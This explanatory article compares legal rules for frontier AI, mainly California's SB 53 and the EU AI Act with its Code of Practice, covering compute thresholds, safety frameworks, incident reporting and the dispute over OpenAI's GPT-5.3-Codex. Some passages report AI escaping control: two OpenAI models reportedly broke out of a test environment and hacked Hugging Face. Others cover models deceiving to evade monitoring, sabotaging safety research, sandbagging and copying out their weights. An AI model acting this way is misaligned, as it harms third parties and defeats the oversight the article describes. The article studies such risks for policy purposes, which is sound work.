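# Legal rules for frontier AI: safety plans, outside audits and incident reports compared with training-data disclosure

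## Four kinds of rule and the models they cover

Frontier AI regulation places legal duties on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union's AI Act began to bind the makers of such models in August 2025, California passed its own law that September, and New York and Illinois have since followed. A separate group of rules requires developers to describe their training data. Lawmakers have relied on four kinds of rule: safety plans, audits, incident reports and dataset disclosures.

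Suppose a company is preparing to release a new model. In its safety plan, or safety framework, it might write that before release it will test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and that it will hold the model back if the result passes a stated level. An audit checks whether the company kept its word. An outside firm asks for the test records, compares their dates with the release date and looks for the promised safeguards in the running product. (An evaluation is something else, a test of the model itself. The auditor examines the company.)

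A developer files an incident report after something has gone wrong. For example, a model might deceive its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, gives the developer 15 days from discovery to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. A dataset disclosure is unrelated to such incidents. The company posts a page describing the model's training data, such as public web pages, licensed news archives and novels still under copyright. Readers learn very little from that page about what the model can do.

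### Training compute and the thresholds

Lawmakers did not want to put safety duties on every firm with a chatbot, so they needed a measurable property to separate a few models from the rest. They chose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which the training software adjusts as it works through text. The text comes in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token the computer spends roughly two operations per parameter on predicting what comes next, and roughly four more on working out how to change the parameters. Adding the two gives a rule of thumb, which appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

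C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to its strictest category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The American state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and call a general-purpose model above it a frontier model. Three hypothetical models illustrate how these thresholds apply.

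| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | US state line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×10^10 (70 billion) | 1.5×10^13 (15 trillion) | 6.3×10^24 | below | below |
| 2×10^11 (200 billion) | 2×10^13 (20 trillion) | 2.4×10^25 | above | below |
| 5×10^11 (500 billion) | 4×10^13 (40 trillion) | 1.2×10^26 | above | above |

The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model has safety duties in Europe but none under the American state laws. The two compute thresholds also differ in legal force. A provider can contest the EU's presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 based on other criteria. California makes its 10^26 threshold part of its definition of a frontier model.

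The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models are sparse, meaning that only a fraction of their parameters is active at a time, so multiplying by the full number overstates the compute. A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 operations.

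Laws differ in which compute they count toward the total. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it discards. The EU excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities the developer then distils into a smaller one. Excluding the parent's training leaves a gap, because a distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability with a fraction of the counted compute.

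The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider honestly believes is accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't affect which rules cover the model at 2.4×10^25. But if the estimate of 1.2×10^26 were 30% too high, the true figure would be 8.4×10^25, which is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. SB 53's definition has no formula or margin of error, so a developer that close to the threshold bears the risk of a miscount.

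California adds a revenue test. A large frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would still have to report incidents and publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports that critics see a "regulatory cliff" here, because a company might keep its training runs just below 10^26 operations or arrange its business to stay under the revenue threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder to stay under the revenue threshold, but little in the definition discourages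 a company from keeping its training runs below the compute threshold.

The EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose AI model is far lower than all of these. The model must have taken more than 10^23 operations to train and must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Its examples show how much the amount of data matters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5×10^22 operations and falls below the threshold, while one with only 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens reaches 1.3×10^23. In exceptional cases, a model's actual capabilities override the criterion. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can do nothing else, and a smaller model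 can qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

All three models in the table were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. EU law therefore requires their providers to publish a summary of the training data, even when it imposes no safety duties on them.

The thresholds cover very different numbers of models, and those numbers are expected to grow. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* counted at least 201 models above 10^23 when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that in April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 to February 2025 (Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI) and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. For the end of 2028, *Trends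 in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148 for the latter. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

### From voluntary commitments to statutes

The safety rules began as promises that companies made to the Biden administration and under the G7 group of large democracies. These promises pointed towards public transparency reports. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which kept the emphasis on public transparency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that these commitments reserved further detail for trusted parties, such as a developer's home government. The major developers then published safety frameworks.

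What developers published was uneven, and no regulator could make them keep to it. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 large developers on how much they disclosed. The average scores were 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for what they did about those risks and 32% for where their data came from.

California's first attempt at a statute went well beyond the promises. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, assess it before deployment and hire a third-party auditor to check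 their compliance. It would also have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the scheme, and a developer whose model caused death or serious damage could have had to pay up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its threshold. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so it would have applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions but none to a small model in a high-risk setting. He accepted that the state could not wait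 for a catastrophe before acting.

The governor had meanwhile asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of the question. Their working group's California Report came out in June 2025. It endorses no particular bill and proposes an approach it calls "trust but verify". It argues that policy should draw on developers' knowledge, because they know more about their models than anyone else does, but that outsiders must be able to check their claims, because developers also have money at stake. To support the case for outside checks, Bommasani and colleagues cite past examples, particularly tobacco companies that suppressed independent research and oil companies whose internal work on climate change never fully reached the public. They add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

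The report argues for each of the safety tools. Publishing safety practices lets outsiders see how a developer matches remedies to risks, but a developer can disclose only what it knows, so the report considers disclosure insufficient without outside assessment. Independent assessors are more numerous and varied than any in-house team, and they have no contract with the developer to protect. When the report was written, many could not work freely because companies' terms of service often prohibited safety research and researchers risked losing their accounts. For incidents, the report favours mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by the public, with "incident" defined narrowly, at least at first. It acknowledges that some evidence suggests compliance is low even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

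Bommasani and colleagues partly answer Newsom on thresholds. A legislator could sort developers by headcount, which would spare small firms. A model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or its number of users, might track the danger better than compute does, but test scores exist only once the model is built, and user numbers only after release. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and so knows in advance which duties will apply. But training compute is becoming a worse measure, because developers now get part of their gains by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question, which no training threshold counts, and because the compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling. The report recommends choosing thresholds that fit the purpose of each rule and keeping the power to replace the measure as well as the cutoff.

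Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law keeps the 10^26 threshold that his veto message had criticised, so the objection about small, dangerous models still applies. SB 1047 could have blocked a release, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report. Amendments removed an early draft's requirement for yearly audits from 2030. A badly placed threshold harms developers less if crossing it means publishing a document than if it could mean a ban. This makes the compromise easier to defend from the industry's side, but the lighter duties do not protect the public from a dangerous model below the threshold. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors called its demands on large companies minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. New York and Illinois then took up similar frameworks, according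 to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice.

### Where the dataset rules came from

Rules on training data grew out of older disputes about who owns information and who may use it. Developers train models on vast amounts of text, images and video, much of it under copyright, and authors and publishers often cannot tell whether their work was used. The European Commission says this is why the EU requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content.

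California's counterpart, AB 2013, became law in the 2024 session in which SB 1047 failed. It covers copyright too, but privacy and consumer information also shaped it. Developers must state whether their data include personal information, and they must post their disclosures on their own websites, where consumers can read them. Bommasani and colleagues add reasons for disclosure that are closer to safety, since a dataset may contain images of child abuse or material that an attacker planted to corrupt the model. Copyright and privacy concerns don't depend on how powerful a model is, so AB 2013 has no compute threshold. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, including many that no safety law covers.

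## Published safety plans under California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Every large frontier developer must now write, implement and comply with a safety framework and publish it on its website. The law also requires reports on new models and confidential summaries for the state. It protects employees who raise concerns and sets fines. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

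### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A safety framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, which the act defines both by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of the harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

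- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many large harms. If a model carries out two separate cyberattacks that each cause $600 million of damage, neither reaches the threshold, and the act doesn't add them together. An attack that costs $300 million to repair and lowers the victim's market value by $5 billion doesn't qualify either, because a separate provision excludes lost equity value. A single incident that causes forty deaths and fifteen serious injuries probably would qualify, since the threshold appears to combine deaths and injuries.

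The condition about human oversight matters most for hacking. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a billion-dollar break-in, the model has had human oversight, so the cyberattack clause would seem not to apply. The biological weapons clause applies whether or not a person is in charge. Some other harms fall outside the definition at any scale because they aren't on its list, such as giving millions of people bad medical advice or screening out job applicants by race.

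The act also makes three exceptions. A developer need not count the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model, such as a textbook chapter on a pathogen. It also need not count the risk from lawful activity by the federal government, or from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

### What a framework must cover

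The act requires the developer to describe how it approaches each of ten topics. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company sorts its models by danger, illustrates what the main topics involve.

A developer has to explain how it sets and checks the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. For cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) describes a High model as one good enough at coding and reasoning to enable real-world harm, particularly if someone automates it or uses it at scale. The Critical threshold is much higher. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* that a model can meet it by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them, all without help. A model can also meet it by devising and carrying out an entirely new attack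 on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

The developer must then describe the precautions it takes when a model reaches a threshold. At the High threshold, OpenAI's policy calls for tighter security, safeguards against misuse by the public, and help for other organisations' cybersecurity teams. It also calls for protections against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour by the model when the company uses it heavily in its own research. Fortune reports that OpenAI has promised not to release a High model until it has safeguards in place. One possible safeguard is trusted access, which restricts the most advanced capabilities to approved users. A framework must also describe how the company reviews its tests and precautions before it releases a model or uses it extensively in house.

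The plan must also describe how the developer uses outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks and check whether its precautions work. The act does not require a developer to hire any. A company could meet this requirement by describing a policy of relying almost entirely on its own staff, but it would have to disclose the extent of outside involvement each time it released a model.

Frameworks must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights, the model's trained parameters, from theft and tampering by its own staff or outsiders. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it.

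A developer must explain how its internal governance makes sure that staff follow the framework. OpenAI, for example, cites the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group when it classifies a model. A developer must also say how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A company may work with a model for months before customers see it, and the framework is the public's only way to learn what precautions apply during that time.

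The remaining topics are the use of national and international standards, the response to critical safety incidents, and the criteria for updating the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to allow a company to change its framework, release a model under the new terms the next day, and publish the new version and justification four weeks later.

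An earlier draft of the bill would have required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" describing their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the Legislature's digests of successive versions. The enacted version requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the law's ten topics, which leaves much more room for general statements.

### Model reports and confidential summaries

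The framework describes a company's general practices. The act's other documents apply to particular models or periods, and some of them are not public.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report, basic facts | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone |
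| Transparency report, risk summaries | Large frontier developers | By the same release | Anyone |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services |

The developer must disclose basic facts that are easy to provide: its website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework.

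A system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models, satisfies the requirement if it includes this information. In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, OpenAI reported that it was treating the model as High for biology and, for the first time, for cybersecurity, though it had no definitive evidence that the model met the cybersecurity threshold. It also reported that the model did not reach High for improving AI systems. Readers can learn from the card how OpenAI classified the model and, in outline, why. SB 53 requires only summaries, so a company need not publish the underlying test results.

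Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. A model needs no transparency report, however capable it is, if it stays inside the company or is shared with an outside firm mainly for testing. Summaries of the risks from internal use partly fill this gap, but only the state receives them. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Office must produce an anonymised report each year on critical safety incidents, but the act requires no similar report on the internal-use summaries.

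Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore ask for the full version later, but the company decides what to redact without needing an official's approval.

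### How a company's own plan becomes binding

Under SB 53, each company publishes its own safety plan and faces fines if it fails to follow it. The law doesn't set a test that a model must pass or a level of danger at which a company must withhold it.

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework. It also faces one if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This good-faith exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework can still be liable for breaking it.

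The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large frontier developers. The act doesn't specify how to count violations when a breach lasts for months or affects several models. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although some of the act's duties also apply to smaller ones.

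In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI pledges to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. If researchers kept training an unreleased model that met the definition before anyone had specified those controls, OpenAI would have failed to comply with its framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The state would have to prove that the model met OpenAI's own definition of Critical and that the work continued, but not that the model had hurt anyone. Without the pledge, the same conduct would not have breached the framework.

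This assumes that OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to meet its duty under SB 53. The company's critics treat it that way. In July, Nolan called the framework a voluntary commitment, which is accurate for its content, since California did not require OpenAI to promise a halt. But once a large developer publishes a promise as part of the framework that the act requires, it is legally bound to keep it.

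SB 53 does not impose an enforceable duty of care, although Brookings argues that its catastrophic-risk standard creates one that regulators and courts can assess. The Legislature says in the act's opening findings that safety will partly depend on "due care," but none of the enforceable provisions requires it. In a penalty case over the framework, a court would compare the company's conduct with its plan, and a careless plan would not in itself be a violation.

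### Employees who report a breach

If OpenAI broke its pledge on an unreleased model, few outsiders would be able to tell. The company might disclose the breach in its quarterly summary, but it writes that summary itself, so an employee is more likely to reveal it.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. An engineer on a safety team who saw training continue past the Critical threshold could report the broken pledge without showing that a disaster was near.

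The developer may not retaliate against employees for such reports or use contracts or internal policies to stop them. In court, the employee must show that reporting more likely than not contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A judge can order temporary relief during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

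Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who filed the report, and share reports with the company's officers and directors at least quarterly, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not see it.

The act does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports. The earlier digests refer to employees in general, but the final version protects only those who work on incident risk. A programmer elsewhere in the company who noticed a violation would have to rely on an older California law that protects employees who report illegal conduct.

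### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon claimed that the release had violated OpenAI's own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The claim concerned safeguards against misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developer intended. The Preparedness Framework requires such safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the Midas Project argued that the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

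OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card. On that reading, the additional safeguards apply only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in the company's tests and that its internal experts agreed.

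Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found nothing ambiguous in the same documents. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the conclusion about autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests while it developed better ones.

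OpenAI's weakest point is how it handled uncertainty. When it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached High, it applied the stricter classification. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but it concluded that the model fell short of the threshold and did not apply the additional safeguards. The difference may be justified if the proxy tests were more conclusive for autonomy. But the framework's protection against a deceptive model depended on a measurement that OpenAI knew was indirect.

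If the clarification in the system card only explained what the framework already meant, OpenAI had nothing further to publish. If it changed the meaning, it was arguably a material modification, and SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the revised framework with a justification within 30 days. The act has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give OpenAI's own interpretation.

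No court has had to do so, as far as the coverage shows. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Nolan wrote about the dispute again in July and mentioned no enforcement action.

### The Critical threshold after July 2026

By then OpenAI had a more serious problem, because in July two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an internal test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days. The incident undermined the defence OpenAI had used in February, at least for its newer models. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked Nolan where the misalignment safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

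Several safety advocates thought the models had also reached Critical, in which case the pledge to halt development would apply. Calvin thought at least the unreleased model met the definition, and Johnston said a plain reading supported this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, argued that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked.

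Johnston also said OpenAI could contest this, because the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have shown that the models could find the most serious kind, such as flaws that give an intruder control over the core of an operating system. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

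In August OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company had paused some internal work involving Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. This is the closest a company has come so far to carrying out its most demanding promise, to halt further development, though pausing "some" internal work may fall short of that. To judge, an outsider would need to know which work stopped, which continued and what OpenAI had specified before it resumed. SB 53 does not require the company to publish any of that for an unreleased model.

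California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies, but its title page lists the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

### Weak plans and the evidence they produce

Johnston called OpenAI's alleged violation in February "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 asks for so little. A company must adopt a safety plan and describe it honestly, but it chooses the plan and can change it when it wants to. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Before the bill passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its approach as "very light-touch". Winshell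 (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 may discourage strong safety plans, because a developer that breaks its own published framework could face a penalty. Suppose two developers each have an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks by itself. One has pledged to stop development at that point, while the other has written only that it will consider suitable precautions. If both consider precautions and then continue development, the first has broken its framework and the second has complied. A vague promise therefore creates less legal risk than a precise one, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to write the vague one.

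Publication gives companies some reason not to write vague or weak plans. Customers, journalists and rival companies can see a vague plan, and a company that weakens a strong one has to publish its reasons. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI in February only because the framework and the system card were both public. Publication was of limited use, however, because OpenAI could rely on ambiguous wording in its defence.

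The main reply to the objection is that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in policies that don't work because AI changes so quickly, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies disclose what they do about risks, which gives lawmakers evidence for later rules. John Bailey takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the centre-right American Enterprise Institute. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

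Some of the Carnegie writers have close ties to the policy they assess. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the working group whose recommendations SB 53 follows, and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. These ties give them unusual knowledge of how the law works and reasons to want it to succeed. Even so, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that California still has to build up its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also want the state to decide early how detailed a framework should be, among other questions.

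Their argument is persuasive as a case against writing detailed technical standards in 2025, but weaker as a defence of how SB 53 gathers evidence. Companies write the frameworks, the model reports and the internal-use summaries themselves. Moses claims that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. The state has few ways to find out whether that is true of every company. The Carnegie report says that the "trust but verify" approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, but no provision of SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services inspect a developer or demand the tests behind a summary. The Attorney General can investigate, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation.

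Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If New York and Illinois apply their similar laws differently, lawmakers can compare the results to get more evidence. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state, international and voluntary rules up to June 2026, found that governments still disagree on key definitions and on whom the rules should cover, which makes comparison harder.

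Events have already led to proposals for stricter rules. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations by 16 November on mandatory independent verification, emergency shutdown mechanisms and broader incident reporting. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, had asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A developer could not avoid these duties by leaving them out of its framework.

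OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. It says its new safeguards have taken substantial engineering work and computing power and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that similar requirements could create a "moat" around established developers if they eventually applied to more companies, because newer ones would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He also accepted that increasingly capable models may need such protections. If lawmakers kept SB 53's revenue threshold, the smallest companies would be exempt from OpenAI's additions.

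## Safety duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union also makes developers write safety plans, but it starts from a duty to deal with the danger itself. *Article 55* of the AI Act applies to any company that provides a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk in the EU. The company must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
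- assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under this definition, unlike SB 53's, a model that helped manipulate millions of voters could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone.

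Article 55 doesn't specify how to measure a risk or when a risk is too high. Independent experts supplied those details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which has one chapter on safety and security, one on documentation and one on copyright. The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), contains ten commitments for companies that sign the code.

### One risk from identification to release

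Suppose a signatory has trained a model that writes software unusually well and wants to release it in Europe. During training, the signatory has run quick automated tests at set points, for example each time the training compute doubled. Before release, it must carry out a full assessment, including of how much the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: large-scale cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy or to critical infrastructure. They write scenarios for each risk, such as one in which a criminal gang with little technical skill uses the model to find flaws in hospital software and write working attacks.

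The company then analyses the risk, beginning with information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks and the abilities of rival models. Next it tests the model, for example by building a copy of a small firm's network and seeing how far the model can break in. If the model refuses, testers learn about its safeguards but very little about its skill, so they need a version with as few safeguards as possible, and the tools and computing power a real attacker might use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and they require some open-ended testing to catch behaviour nobody thought to look for.

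To get from a test score to the risk of a hospital losing its records, the company works through the scenario step by step: how the gang gets access, which tasks the model does for it, and how many hospitals run the software. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or a plain rating such as "moderate".

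To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company applies criteria from its own safety plan. For cyberattacks these must include tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. A simple scheme might have three:

| Tier | What the model can do without help |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find common flaws in small programs |
| 2 | Break into a poorly defended network |
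| 3 | Break into a well-defended network |

If the model usually breaks into the poorly defended network but fails in all 20 attempts on the well-defended one, it falls in tier 2. But 20 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The testers may also have missed a better way of prompting the model. The Code requires a safety margin for such uncertainties, for later improvements in the model and for safeguards that users might get around. The margin only has to be "appropriate", and the Code gives no figure. A cautious company would treat this model as close to tier 3.

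The company then adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for attacks, filtering what users send and receive, or restricting access at first to vetted users. These safeguards have to withstand people who try to defeat them. The company must also protect the model's weights. The Code asks for protection against outside attackers comparable to a group of ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million, and against insiders, including the model itself. It lists sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, as a way to stop a model from copying its own weights out. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

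With the precautions in place, the company reassesses the risk. It may proceed only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, which can include restricting the model or keeping it off the market, adding safeguards, and repeating the assessment. The same rule covers further development and the company's own use, so it would still apply to a model kept in house.

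The company carries out each of these steps itself, including choosing the tiers. It could be ambitious and set tier 3 where its next model is likely to reach it, or careless and set it out of reach. To guard against carelessness, the Code requires the company to justify its choices in writing to the AI Office.

### What the AI Office and the public can read

Signatories write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework, the EU version of a safety framework, describes the company's general method. The Safety and Security Model Report applies that method to a particular model.

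| Document | Main contents | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk tiers, planned precautions, division of responsibility | The full text, within five business days of internal approval | A summary, where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Model Report | Test results, safeguards, reasons for proceeding | The full text by release, or up to 15 business days later if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report | A summary, on the same condition |

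The Framework must also contain forecasts. In the example, the company would estimate when it will have a model that reaches tier 3 and explain its assumptions. At least once a year, the company must examine whether the Framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record each lapse and the reason.

The Model Report goes well beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires. It includes all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks and describes how the company ran and scored the tests. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The office's staff could read how the model attacked the test network and judge for themselves whether it came close to succeeding. Random selection makes it harder for the company to send only reassuring examples.

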